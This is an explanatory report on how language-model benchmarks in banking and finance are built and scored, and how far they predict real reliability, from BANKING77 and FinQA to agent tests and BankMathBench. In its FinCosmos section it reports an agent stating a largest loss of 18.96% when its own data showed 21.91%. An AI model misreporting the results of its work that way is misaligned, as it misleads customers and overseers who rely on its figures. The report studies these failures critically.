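# Benchmarks for language models in banking and finance, and how far they measure real-world reliability

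## What banks ask of language models and how a benchmark tests it

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes text in response to what a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Banks use them to answer customers, read documents, do calculations and, in fewer cases, make changes to accounts. Before a bank lets a model do any of this, it needs some idea of how often the model will make mistakes. The usual way to find out is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers run on several models to compare them.

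### Where banks use language models

Customer service is the use of language models in banking that the public sees. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed firms around the world for the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* and found that 74% had AI customer support at the pilot stage or beyond, more than for any other front-office use. In the same survey, 70% of firms named false or unreliable output as a top risk.

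Banks also use language models internally. Kell (2026) reports in *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* that Bank of America has given more than 18,000 service representatives an assistant that offers them guidance as they deal with customers. Staff at Citigroup have a tool that summarises, translates and compares documents. Both kinds of work involve calculation, because a customer who asks about a deposit or a loan usually wants a number. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote *BankMathBench*, a set of calculation questions about deposits, savings and loans, because earlier tests had left out everyday matters such as the interest due after an early withdrawal.

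To change an account, a model needs access to the bank's software. Developers call a model with such access an agent. It can look up records, alter them and send messages. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, asked firms about agents in a survey they published in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents and 46% let them act within set rules, but only 2% gave them broad autonomy. About 16% used agents for automated messages to customers, and no more than 9% used them, or planned to within a year, for sensitive steps such as starting a payment. These last two figures are much lower than the 74% in the worldwide survey, partly because that survey counted pilots and AI support of every kind. Still, the FCA's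 *Mills Review* (2026) describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

### A customer who wants to close an account early

Suppose a customer asks in a bank's app what they will get back if they close their savings account early, but doesn't give an amount, a date or a product name. A good consultation, the exchange in which customer and bank work out what the customer needs and what applies to them, has to establish all three.

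Before calculating anything, whoever answers must identify the account, since the customer may hold two, and establish when it opened and when the customer wants to close it. They must then find the terms for that account, which may differ from those the bank advertises today. The figures below are invented and assume that the customer put £10,000 into a one-year account at 4% simple interest and closes it after exactly half a year.

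| What the terms provide on early closure | Interest | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| The full 4% rate up to the day of closure | £200.00 | £10,200.00 |
| The full rate, less 90 days' interest | £101.37 | £10,101.37 |
| A reduced rate of 1% for the whole period | £50.00 | £10,050.00 |
| No closure before the end of the year | – | Nothing until the year is up |

Each row needs only school arithmetic. The hard part is knowing which row applies, and real accounts have more rows than this. Tax and preferential rates, which Lee and colleagues include in their harder questions, can each change the figure again.

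The customer also needs to know that, under the 1% terms, closing now means giving up £150 of the interest the account would have earned so far at the full rate. They can't learn this from "£10,050" alone. If the assistant cannot see the terms, it should say so and offer to find out. A confident figure from the wrong row could lead someone to close an account they would otherwise have kept.

### From a request to a test item

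*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for an ability. Its example is GSM8K, a mathematics test in which the ability is multi-step reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the answer key.

The early-closure request could become a test item in the same way. The task might read: "A customer puts £10,000 into a one-year account at 4% simple interest. The bank pays 1% a year on early closure. How much does the customer receive after six months?" The answer key, the list of correct answers, contains £10,050. A scoring rule determines whether the model's reply counts as right, and the benchmark's headline figure is the average score over all the items.

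That average doesn't show which kinds of questions a model gets wrong. A model that scores 80% might make its errors at random, or it might get every question about maturity right and every question about early closure wrong. The average also has a margin of error. If 100 questions are drawn at random from a larger pool, a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 72% to 88%, so a model that scores 84% may be no better. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

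### Three ways to score a reply

Under exact match, an answer is correct only if it equals the stored answer after a program removes differences in format. If the stored answer is £10,050, "£10,050.00" and "10,050 pounds" both pass, while "£10,200" and "a little over £10,000" fail. The rule takes few resources to apply and produces the same result every time, which helps to explain why 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used it for at least part of their scoring. The score doesn't depend on whether the model explains its answer, or how clearly.

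Many good replies have no single correct wording, so researchers use markers to score them. A marker might give the early-closure reply one point each for stating the right amount, saying that a reduced rate applies, and telling the customer how much interest they lose by closing now. A reply that gave only the right amount would earn one point out of three. Human markers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model, known as a model judge. In the same review, 17.1% of benchmarks used model judges and 13.0% used human ratings.

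A model acting as a judge can be wrong. In *Bank-World*, a benchmark of 50 tasks set in two simulated banks, Rupawalla (2026) had a second model re-mark the attempts that a first had marked. On the tasks that involved a conversation, the two judges agreed on 96.4% of the criteria that needed judgment. Rupawalla points out that this agreement does not establish that a grade is correct, since both judges may make the same mistake.

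A state check suits agents because it looks at what they did. The researchers give the agent a mock bank with its own database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that correct service would have produced, in which the savings account is closed, £10,050 has been added to the customer's current account, and nothing else has changed. The check can catch an agent that follows a customer's request when the bank's rules require something else. In τ-Banking, the set of simulated customer conversations that Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built for *τ-Knowledge*, one customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card that the rules require it to cancel. The method rarely needs a judge. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a later study that uses τ-Banking, reports that only one of the 97 tasks involves one. But a check on the database alone does not cover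 what the agent said, so an agent that closed the savings account without mentioning the lost £150 would pass.

### Validity and reliability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The early-closure item above tests whether a model can apply stated terms to stated amounts, and it may be an excellent measure of that skill. It is a poor measure of skill in consultations, because the model does not have to identify the account or find the terms.

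Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores forecast results in actual use. A bank could check it by ranking several models on a benchmark, using each for the same kind of enquiry, and seeing whether the ranking held. A test can have some predictive validity with little construct validity. For example, models that are good at interest calculations may also tend to be good at asking sensible questions, in which case an arithmetic test would identify the better assistant without measuring what makes it better. Such a forecast is fragile because a developer can raise a model's score by training it hard on interest calculations, without improving its conversation.

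For a bank, reliability means giving correct service consistently, across repeated attempts and varied customers. It differs from accuracy, the share of all attempts that succeed. Suppose two assistants are each 50% accurate across ten kinds of request. Assistant A always handles five kinds correctly and always fails at the other five, while Assistant B has an even chance of success on every request. A bank could rely on A for the five kinds it handles correctly and send the rest to human staff, but it could not rely on B for any of them.

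Researchers measure this with pass^k, the share of tasks that a model completes in all *k* independent attempts. With *k* = 4, Assistant A scores 50% and Assistant B scores 0.5⁴, or about 6%. To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task a fixed number of times. If a model completes a task in *c* of eight attempts, the pass^4 estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick four attempts from the *c* successes, divided by the 70 ways to pick four from all eight. A model that succeeds in six of eight attempts has 75% accuracy on the task, but its pass^4 estimate is only 15/70, or 21%.

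Rupawalla found differences of this size on the 25 conversational tasks in *Bank-World*. Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 each completed 36.5% of their attempts, but their pass^4 figures were 10.17% and 3.09%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest completion rate, at 44.0% compared with 42.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but Sol had the higher pass^4, at 28.63% compared with 15.54%. The models' successes were distributed differently across tasks. Sol completed five tasks in all eight attempts and never completed 11, while Grok completed no task in all eight attempts and never completed three. With so few tasks, the differences in completion rate were statistically inconclusive, so the ranking may well change on another set. Every model in the group showed a large gap between completing a task sometimes and completing it every time.

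Repeating an identical task is also an easier test than real use, since two customers with the same problem seldom describe it in the same words. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that models differ substantially in how much superficial rewording of the instructions affects them. It also reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were generally more reliable than other models, but that their gains in reliability lagged behind their gains in accuracy. A bank that moves to a more accurate model therefore cannot assume that consistency will improve as much.

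### From a score to trust in an assistant

A bank that trusts an assistant because of its benchmark score is making three inferences, any of which can be wrong even if the other two are right.

The first step in the chain is **from a benchmark's questions to the type of task they represent**. A model that correctly answers 80% of a benchmark's early-closure questions should answer about 80% of similar questions. This does not follow if the questions are too few or too alike, the answer key contains mistakes, or the questions were in the model's training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls performance beyond a benchmark's own questions "generalized accuracy". It has proposed a statistical method for estimating this accuracy that accounts for each question's difficulty, and has tried the method on 22 models and three general benchmarks.

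The next step is **from the task to whole consultations**. The early-closure customer needs an assistant to identify the account, find the terms, do the calculation, explain the result and admit what is unknown. If an assistant managed each of these five things 95% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would get all five right in only 77% of consultations. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so the figure is only a rough guide to how small failure rates add up. *Bank-World* provides direct evidence of such failures. In the tasks without a conversation, Rupawalla counted 574 attempts in which the model reached an acceptable main decision, and in 173 of them (30%) it left the required actions incomplete.

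The last step in the chain is **from consultations to customer outcomes**, which also depend on what the customer does. A customer may misunderstand the correct figure and close the account at a loss they did not intend. Another may close it knowingly, to pay off a credit card that costs far more than the lost interest, and be better off. A wrong answer may do no harm if a member of staff catches it before the money moves.

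Each kind of evidence helps to check one or more of these steps. Fixed question sets mainly help to check the step from items to a type of task, as do synthetic questions, which a program or a language model writes in place of a customer. Reviews of the benchmarks help to show whether the items and the answer key are good enough to support that step. Simulated conversations, in which a language model plays the customer, also help to check the step from tasks to consultations, although the simulated customer may be more orderly than a real one. Real customers' questions, marked by people or models, test whether the items resemble what customers ask. Trials with consumers can measure outcomes, usually for a modest number of people and decisions. Observing an assistant at work in a bank covers real consultations and sometimes their results, but the bank seldom has an answer key for its customers'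 questions.

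## Question sets drawn from exams, company filings and analysts' work

Most fixed question sets in finance use material that is easy to get, such as financial news, company reports and exam questions. Listed companies have to publish their reports, and exam questions come with answers. Banks keep their conversations with customers private, so researchers have built far fewer tests from those conversations.

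### Sorting sentences and customer queries

In the simplest question sets, the model labels short pieces of text. The Financial PhraseBank contains sentences about companies, which the model classes as positive, negative or neutral. FiQA has a similar task for tweets and headlines. According to CFA UK's *LLM BENCHMARK UPDATE* (2026), a post on a forum for investment professionals, these sets are scored with versions of a statistic called F1. For a single label, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct with the share of the sentences deserving the label that the model found.

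Micro F1 pools all the labels and equals accuracy when every sentence has exactly one label. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, weighted by how common each label is. If 60% of the sentences are neutral, a program that always answers "neutral" gets a micro F1 of 60% but a weighted F1 of 45%, so a ranking should not mix the two measures.

BANKING77, which the company PolyAI published in 2020, is closer to retail banking. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BANKING77*, it contains 13,083 customer service queries, each labelled with one of 77 customer intents. For example, the query "I am still waiting on my card?" has the label "card_arrival". Models are scored only on whether they return the correct label, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they can answer the query.

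Many of the labels in BANKING77 overlap. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) point to "Why hasn't my transfer gone through" and "Why is my transfer still pending?", which mean the same thing but have different labels. Some labels are wrong. For example, a query about how many days a new card takes is filed under "contactless_not_working". Ying and Thomas used two automatic methods to flag more than 1,400 of the 10,003 training queries (14%) as possible errors.

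The true error rate is probably lower. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had people check labels that an algorithm had flagged in ten other datasets, and only 51% proved wrong (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*). At that rate, about 7% of BANKING77's training labels would be wrong, though one of the two methods Ying and Thomas used was their own and may be more or less accurate. They also found that removing the flagged queries raised a classifier's accuracy from 88.2% to 92.4%. Part of that gain would occur even if the flagged labels were correct, because one of their methods flags queries that are hard for a similar classifier to place.

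Researchers still use BANKING77. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) kept the disputed labels, including the errors, so that its results would be comparable with earlier ones. *TRACER* (2026) used the set to test a system that gives easy queries to a lightweight classifier and the rest to a large model. The classifier handled "I returned an item but don't see it on my account?" but passed "Why hasn't my return cleared my account?" to the large model, so a small change of wording can still affect which model handles a query.

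A working assistant may not need such fine distinctions. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes Ryt AI, a retail banking assistant that sorts messages into a few broad intents, such as payments and general questions. Ryt AI uses the earlier conversation to classify each message, whereas BANKING77 presents each message on its own.

### Calculating from a company report

FinQA, first published in 2021, tests whether a model can find figures in the earnings reports of large US companies and calculate with them. Financial experts wrote the questions. Each question comes with a table, the paragraphs around it and a short program that produces the answer. The test set has 1,147 questions.

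One of them, which *TAT-LLM* (2024) reproduces, asks for the percentage change in cash flow hedges in 2011 compared with 2010. (A cash flow hedge is a contract that protects a company against swings in future payments.) These are the figures the model needs:

| | 2011 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow hedges | 153.7 | 139.9 |

Researchers often turn the table into text first. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) follows the original FinQA method, in which a template turns each cell into a phrase like "the 2011 of cash flow hedges is 153.7". The model then has to pick the two relevant figures from everything else in the extract and set up the calculation. In FinQA's notation the program is:

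`subtract(153.7, 139.9), divide(#0, 139.9)`

Here `#0` stands for the result of the first step, 13.8. Dividing 13.8 by 139.9 gives 0.0986, a rise of 9.86%. A scoring script puts the model's final number into a standard format and compares it with the stored answer. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (November 2026), which still uses FinQA, scores only this final number and does not ask the model for the program.

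The model in *TAT-LLM* used 375.0 instead of 139.9. With that figure, the same calculation gives a fall of 59.0%. An assistant that applied the wrong row of a savings account's terms would make the same kind of mistake, reaching a badly wrong answer through correct arithmetic.

Studies disagree about how common such mistakes are. In a sample of 100 errors, *TAT-LLM* attributed 71% to wrong, missing or extra figures. The original *FinQA* (2021) paper attributed 15% of 50 errors to retrieval, and *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) attributed 9% of 100. The studies tested different systems and categorized errors differently. When a model takes the wrong number from a correctly retrieved passage, one study counts a retrieval error and another a reasoning error.

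The format of an answer also affects its score. *FinanceReasoning* (2025), which revised several test sets of this type, allows answers to differ from the correct value by up to 0.2%. If the correct value were 9.86%, an answer of 9.9% would fail, though an analyst might well write either. The revised questions reduce this problem by specifying units, signs and the number of decimal places.

TAT-QA, a related set, combines tables with text from company reports, and its answers can be phrases as well as numbers. ConvFinQA, another, splits a calculation into successive questions, so a later question may refer to "the year before" without naming the year. This tests whether a model can follow a conversation, but the questions are fixed in advance, so the model never has to find out what a user wants.

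### Filings, exams and collections

FinanceBench (2023) contains questions about public companies' filings and stores the supporting evidence with each answer. Many answers are sentences, so a person or a model judge has to mark them. In FinRank, a more recent set, an answer counts only if it is correct and the model cites at least one of the right passages, according to *When Self-Verification Hurts*. A bank would also want correct answers with relevant citations from an assistant that quotes account terms.

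Exam sets use questions for professional qualifications, mainly the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) and Financial Risk Manager (FRM) programmes. *FinExam-10K* (2026) has 7,631 CFA and 2,567 FRM questions. Three reviewers with relevant training divided the questions between them and corrected the wording, options and answers. A lead curator then reviewed all 10,198. The difficulty labels, which are based on the results of 17 models, class 6,578 questions (64.5%) as easy and only 1,437 as hard.

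An exam question supplies the relevant facts and usually a short list of possible answers, one of which is right. A high score shows that a model knows the syllabus and can apply it when given all the facts it needs, but customers seldom provide them all.

Collections such as FinBen combine many existing datasets, for tasks from sentiment analysis to question answering, and make it easy to test a model on all of them. When the scores are averaged, a high score on sentiment can hide a low one on calculation.

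### The Finance Agent Benchmark

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, August 2025) requires the model to find documents itself, whereas the sets described so far supply the material or rely on what the model already knows. Seven experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms helped the researchers identify the common tasks of a junior analyst, then wrote 537 questions in nine categories.

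| Category | What the model has to do | Difficulty | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative retrieval | Find a reported figure | Easy | 102 |
| Qualitative retrieval | Quote or summarise a description, such as a business model | Easy | 97 |
| Numerical reasoning | Calculate from reported figures | Easy | 83 |
| Complex retrieval | Combine information from several documents | Medium | 29 |
| Adjustments | Convert standard accounting figures to adjusted ones | Medium | 43 |
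| Beat or miss | Compare results with management's forecasts | Medium | 69 |
| Trends | Analyse how one company's figures develop | Hard | 33 |
| Financial modelling | Do calculations that need financial expertise | Hard | 47 |
| Market analysis | Compare companies or explain changes in a business | Hard | 34 |

The experts supplied the answer, source documents and solution steps for each question, and a second expert checked the work. The model gets four tools: one to search Google, one to search EDGAR (the US regulator's database of company filings), one to extract and store the text of a web page, and one to query the stored text. After each call, the model is told whether the call worked and can try again.

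GPT-4o split the experts' answers into separate checks for marking, and the researchers reviewed these by hand. One question asks how the gross profit per car sold at Carvana, a US used-car dealer, changed from 2019 to 2024. The answer has five checks: the figure for 2019 ($2,852), the figure for 2024 ($7,196), the annual growth rate (20.3%) and two reasons for the increase. A model judge looks for each of them and for anything that contradicts the expert's answer, and the reply has to pass every check.

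OpenAI's o3 came first with 46.8%, averaged over the nine categories with equal weight for each. Bigeard and colleagues prefer this average because more than half the questions are easy. On the plain share of correct answers, o3 scored 51.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, scored 52.0%, so the paper's statement that no model passed 50% is true only of the category average.

The paper also reports that an expert took 16.8 minutes and cost $25.66 per question, while o3 took 3.1 minutes and cost $3.79. At 51.4% accuracy, o3 cost about $7.40 per correct answer, excluding the cost of checking which answers were correct. The experts' answers form the answer key, so the experts have no accuracy score and the results do not measure the gap in accuracy between models and people.

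Taking more steps to answer a question helped, up to a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 12.1 turns per question, while Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked near the bottom, averaged only 3.5 and sometimes tried to extract information from documents that did not exist. GPT-4o Mini made the most tool calls, 24.8 per question, but it often repeated failed searches unchanged and scored 10.8%.

### What the later versions show

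Vals AI, the company behind the benchmark, has revised it several times. As of November 19, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the version 2.1 results in the company's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* with 69.47%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. The ranking is a poor guide to value for money, since Inkling 2 Small, in sixth place, scored 67.54% at $0.18 per question, compared with $4.83 for the leader.

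The scores of 46.8% and 69.47%, 15 months apart, come from different tests, so the rise can't be read simply as progress. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, from early 2026, used rechecked questions, a new search tool and a new judge, and counted only the 337 private questions. *Finance Agent v2*, from May 2026, changed more. It has 927 questions, most of them harder, in nine largely new categories. Under its new marking rules, each question has "dealbreakers", facts or figures that an answer must contain to earn any credit. An answer that contains them can earn partial credit for the rest.

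Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.37% on version 1.1 and 51.51% on version 2, and DeepSeek V4 fell from 60.39% to 44.08%. Scores rose again for most models tested on both versions 2 and 2.1, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Version 2 | Version 2.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.48% | 65.43% | +11.95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.59% | 67.85% | +9.26 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.40% | 67.66% | +2.26 |
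| Muse Spark Open | 61.34% | 60.66% | −0.68 |

Muse Spark Open ranked third on version 2 and ranks 28th on version 2.1. Some of that drop is due to newer models, but it also now ranks below several models it used to beat. Scores and rankings cannot be compared across versions, even with a fixed correction, so progress can be measured only within a version. On version 2, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51.51% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.59% on the same questions.

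The average also hides large differences between tasks. On version 2, the best model in earnings analysis reached 84.8%, but the best in financial modelling reached only 34.5%. Vals AI also reports how often a model passes every check on a question. Its page gives two figures for the best result, 50.88% and 55.79%, both well below the 65.40% with partial credit. The stricter measure is more relevant for a bank, because a customer who acts on an answer needs all of it to be right.

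### FinCosmos and the unstated request

Finance Agent gives the model complete questions and instructs it not to interact with the user. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents that must find out what the user wants. A language model plays an investor with a trading strategy in mind. The investor gives only a vague idea at first and reveals a detail only if the agent asks about it or proposes it. The agent must then find market data on the web, test the strategy on past prices without using information from after a set date, and deliver the results.

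There is no stored answer. Programs recalculate the reported returns from the agent's list of trades and check the dates of the data, while a model judges whatever depends on meaning. A session is accepted only if it satisfies the simulated investor and passes 15 essential checks.

Cao and colleagues ran four agents and one model without tools three times on each of ten tasks. They accepted none of the 150 sessions. The investor was satisfied in 35, but all 35 failed a check run by a program. In 29 of those, the agent had not supplied the trades or prices needed to verify its returns. A model judge on its own would have accepted 17. In one session, the investor wanted to buy stocks that had recently fallen, but the agent chose stocks that had recently risen. It reported a largest loss of 18.96%, but its own data showed 21.91%, above the investor's 20% limit.

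The agents asked about or proposed only 54% to 64% of the details they had not been told. When a detail never came up, the strategy they delivered was wrong on that detail in 66% to 83% of cases. This matters for banks because their customers also leave out details and can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

The score of zero is partly due to the strictness of the test. Two completeness checks failed in almost every session, and two sessions would have passed without them. A five-minute limit also cut off 70% of the agents' turns. But human experts who reviewed 60 of the failed sessions blamed the agent in 53, and only 25 of the 120 sessions with agents produced the strategy that the investor wanted. An agent that could remember feedback eventually passed all ten tasks, which shows that they are possible, but it needed a median of 34.5 attempts at each, far more than a bank's customer would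 accept.

### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models, because their scores are too close to each other or to the highest score they can realistically reach. This can happen well below 100%. Vals AI retired *TaxEval*, a set of tax questions, as saturated in September 2026, when the top score was 80.38% and the top seven models were within about four points of each other. Faulty questions, disputed answers, strict marking and questions that no current model can answer can all keep scores down.

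Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data, so a correct answer may come from memory. Public question sets are exposed to this, including FinQA, which has been available since 2021. The FinRL Contest, a competition for financial AI, published CFA questions in *Task 2 FinGPT Agents in Real Life* with an instruction not to train on them, but this does not stop programs that collect web pages in bulk from copying them.

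Benchmarks usually guard against training on their questions by keeping some private. *FinExam-10K* holds back 5,088 of its questions, and version 2 of Finance Agent makes only 27 public. A model trained on the public questions should then score noticeably higher on them than on the private ones. Bigeard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on the two parts of their original set, but they calculated it before any of the questions were public. The correlation shows that the parts are similar and provides a baseline for detecting leaks later.

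Even when a benchmark's questions are private, the answers can be public, because company filings are on the web. Cao and colleagues cite research showing that models memorise financial values from before their training cutoff. Bigeard and colleagues asked their experts to concentrate on documents from 2024 onwards, which most models of the time had not seen, but models trained since then have probably seen them.

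### Errors in the answer keys

Some apparent mistakes by models are mistakes in the test. *FinanceReasoning* found unsolvable problems, wrong reference answers and ambiguous wording in test sets derived from FinQA and TAT-QA. One question asks for "the range of" some values, which could mean "70.18 to 81.05" or the difference, 10.87. Exact-match scoring accepts only one of these.

Other audits give error rates, but they count different things.

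| Audit | What the reviewers checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* | 100 FinQA answers that scored as wrong | 7% were due to a faulty question or key |
| *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026) | About 10% of a new multilingual set on company filings | 1.3% of numbers in one task and 2.1% of facts in another needed correction |
| *FinMMDocR* (2025) | 600 draft questions before publication | 82.3% needed revision |

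The 7% is a share of errors, so for a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly, it comes to 1.4% of the whole set. Faults in the answer key matter more as models improve, because a model that made no mistakes of its own would still lose those points. In *Recognition Is Not Grounding*, correcting the answers moved scores by at most 1.4 points on the questions that the experts had reviewed. That would not change a comparison between a strong model and a weak one, but it could reverse the order of two that are nearly level.

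The 82.3% reflects how much work a sound answer key takes. Most of the revisions in *FinMMDocR* concerned the references to the evidence, and only 80 questions needed changes to the solution. The annotators for *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) worked full-time for several weeks and were told to double-check every answer, but the researchers still had to correct some. The researchers also re-reviewed 40 questions about a company's "key financials", because companies do not agree on which figures are key.

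### What these sets leave out

Most of these tests cover the work of analysts and investors. In *BizFinBench.v2*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise existing financial benchmarks for relying on simulated or general-purpose samples and on static tasks. The subject matter is also a problem for a retail bank, because company filings do not contain the terms of a customer's savings account, and knowing how to value a bond does not help someone who wants to close that account early.

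A model that reliably picks the right figure from a crowded report may also be good at picking the right clause from a product's terms, which is the hard part of the early-closure question, but this needs to be tested with real terms. BANKING77 contains retail customers' queries, including requests to close an account, but a model can get full marks without answering any of them. FinCosmos rewards an agent for asking questions, but only about trading strategies. Researchers had to write new questions to test the everyday arithmetic of deposits and loans, as Lee and colleagues did for *BankMathBench*.

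## Synthetic questions about deposits, savings and loans

BankMathBench is a set of 13,839 calculation questions about everyday bank products, in Korean and English. Lee and colleagues, who work at the South Korean online bank KakaoBank and the university KAIST, presented it at a conference on language resources in May 2026. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the questions following detailed instructions, and computer programs calculated the answers.

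The questions have three levels of difficulty. A basic question covers one product, which can be a deposit (the customer pays in a lump sum), a savings plan (the customer pays in regularly) or a loan. An intermediate question compares two products, for example by asking which pays more at maturity and by how much. An advanced question covers one product but adds conditions, such as tax, early withdrawal, a preferential rate, a change in a loan's interest rate or a fee for repaying early. The early-closure item with a 1% reduced rate would be an advanced question.

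| Level | Content | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | One product | 4,472 | 1,118 |
| Intermediate | Two products compared | 3,410 | 849 |
| Advanced | One product with several conditions | 3,192 | 798 |

About half of the questions at each level are in Korean and the rest are in English. The training questions are for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task.

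### How GPT-4o and the researchers built the set

For the basic questions, Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a novelist writing about customers who visit a Korean bank. Each question had to mention the customer's situation, such as a coming wedding or retirement, and state the product, amount, interest rate, term, payment frequency and method of calculating interest. For the intermediate questions, GPT-4o had to vary the figures within set ranges and make clear what the customer wanted to compare. For the advanced questions, a program drew conditions at random and GPT-4o wrote a question around them. The question had to leave out unnecessary numbers and end by asking for a calculable amount.

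The researchers then made the numbers less round, because models handle a rate of 2.5% better than one of 2.93%. They also reversed some questions by giving the answer and asking for one of the original conditions. One original question asks how much interest a customer earns by saving 1,000,000 won a month for two years at 3.5% simple interest. The first payment earns interest for 24 months, the next for 23 and so on down to one, which adds up to 300 months of interest. At 3.5% a year, that comes to 0.875 won for each won of the monthly payment, or 875,000 won in total. The reversed question gives the interest as 1.26 million won and asks for the monthly payment, which is 1.26 million divided by 0.875, or 1,440,000 won.

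Reversed questions, which swap the known and unknown variables in a formula, are a useful addition. *FinMathBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another set of financial questions written entirely by language models, found that models are biased towards the variables that people most often solve a formula for. A model may therefore be able to calculate the interest from a monthly payment but not the payment from the interest.

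GPT-4o wrote each basic solution for the answer key twice, as an ordinary mathematical expression and in LaTeX, a typesetting language. For the harder levels, GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o1-mini, wrote short Python programs. A computer then evaluated the formulas or ran the programs, so the models did none of the arithmetic. The researchers kept a question only if its two solutions gave the same result.

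GPT-4o then wrote a step-by-step explanation of each solution, with tags around every calculation and result. Two banking professionals, each with more than three years' experience in retail banking, reviewed all the questions, explanations and answers. They checked whether a customer might really ask the question, whether the calculation followed the product's rules, and whether units and notation were consistent, and corrected the faults they found.

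### Scores without a calculator

In the main test, a model receives a question with an instruction to show its working and give a final answer. It has one attempt and no calculator. A program scores the answer by exact match. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.2% | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 14.4% | 6.3% |
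| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 66.7% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 61.2% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Fin-o1 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 0.3% |

The top three are closed models, which their developers offer only as a service, while the others are open models that anyone can download and train further. The closed models' scores in Korean were broadly similar, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's 15.8% on the advanced questions was the best result at that level. Each language has only 399 advanced questions, so a score of 10% has a margin of error of about three points either way, which is too wide to separate Claude from Gemini in English.

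Specialised training did not help much. Qwen2.5-Math, trained for mathematics, did no better overall than the ordinary Qwen2.5, and Fin-o1, trained for financial reasoning, got almost every question wrong.

Accuracy falls more from basic to intermediate questions than the extra work seems to explain. If an intermediate question were two basic questions, and a model's errors on them were independent, GPT-4o would get both right about 46% of the time, but it scored 14.4%. He et al. saw a similar pattern when they chained formulas together. GPT-4o scored 72.9% on questions with one formula and 14.0% on questions with four, where independent errors would give about 28%. Longer chains probably produce more awkward numbers as well as more steps, and one wrong result makes every result that depends on it wrong.

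Some of the lowest scores may reflect unfinished or misplaced answers more than poor banking knowledge or arithmetic. Qwen3 8B scored 21.6% on the basic questions in English, while Qwen2.5 7B, a slightly smaller model from the previous generation, scored 60.5%. A newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at arithmetic. Qwen3 8B may have reached its length limit before finishing its reasoning, or put its answer where the scoring program did not check, but Lee and colleagues do not report how many answers failed for such reasons. This matters because Qwen3 8B later became one of their best fine-tuned models, and its low starting score makes the improvement look larger.

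### What the calculator changed

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned 18 open models on the training questions. None had more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They tested each model again without a calculator and then with one. With the calculator, the model writes a formula between tags, a program works it out, and the model continues from the result. The averages for the questions in Korean show how much fine-tuning and the calculator each contributed.

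| Level | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18.0% | 54.4% | 75.7% |
| Intermediate | 0.8% | 4.8% | 75.9% |
| Advanced | 0.5% | 0.6% | 63.4% |

Fine-tuning alone tripled the average score on basic questions but left the average on advanced questions almost unchanged. Adding a calculator raised the advanced average by 63 points. The English results showed the same pattern. In English with a calculator, the strongest model overall, Qwen3 8B, scored 85.2% on basic questions, 92.7% on intermediate and 74.0% on advanced.

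The reason is that exact match requires every digit to be right, and language models are poor at long multiplication. They predict a number a few digits at a time from the text so far, which doesn't guarantee a correct product. In one of the published errors, a model was asked for the value of 1,505,400,000 won after two years at 2.89% compound interest. It wrote the correct formula, 1,505,400,000 × 1.0289², but gave 1,581,999,996 won instead of 1,593,669,445. The answer is only 0.7% too low, but it scores the same as a wild guess. After fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B's typical error on the advanced questions was below 2%, yet it got fewer than 2% of them exactly right.

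When models could use a calculator, intermediate questions were no longer harder than basic ones. Comparing two products had been difficult mainly because it involved more calculations, and so more chances for error.

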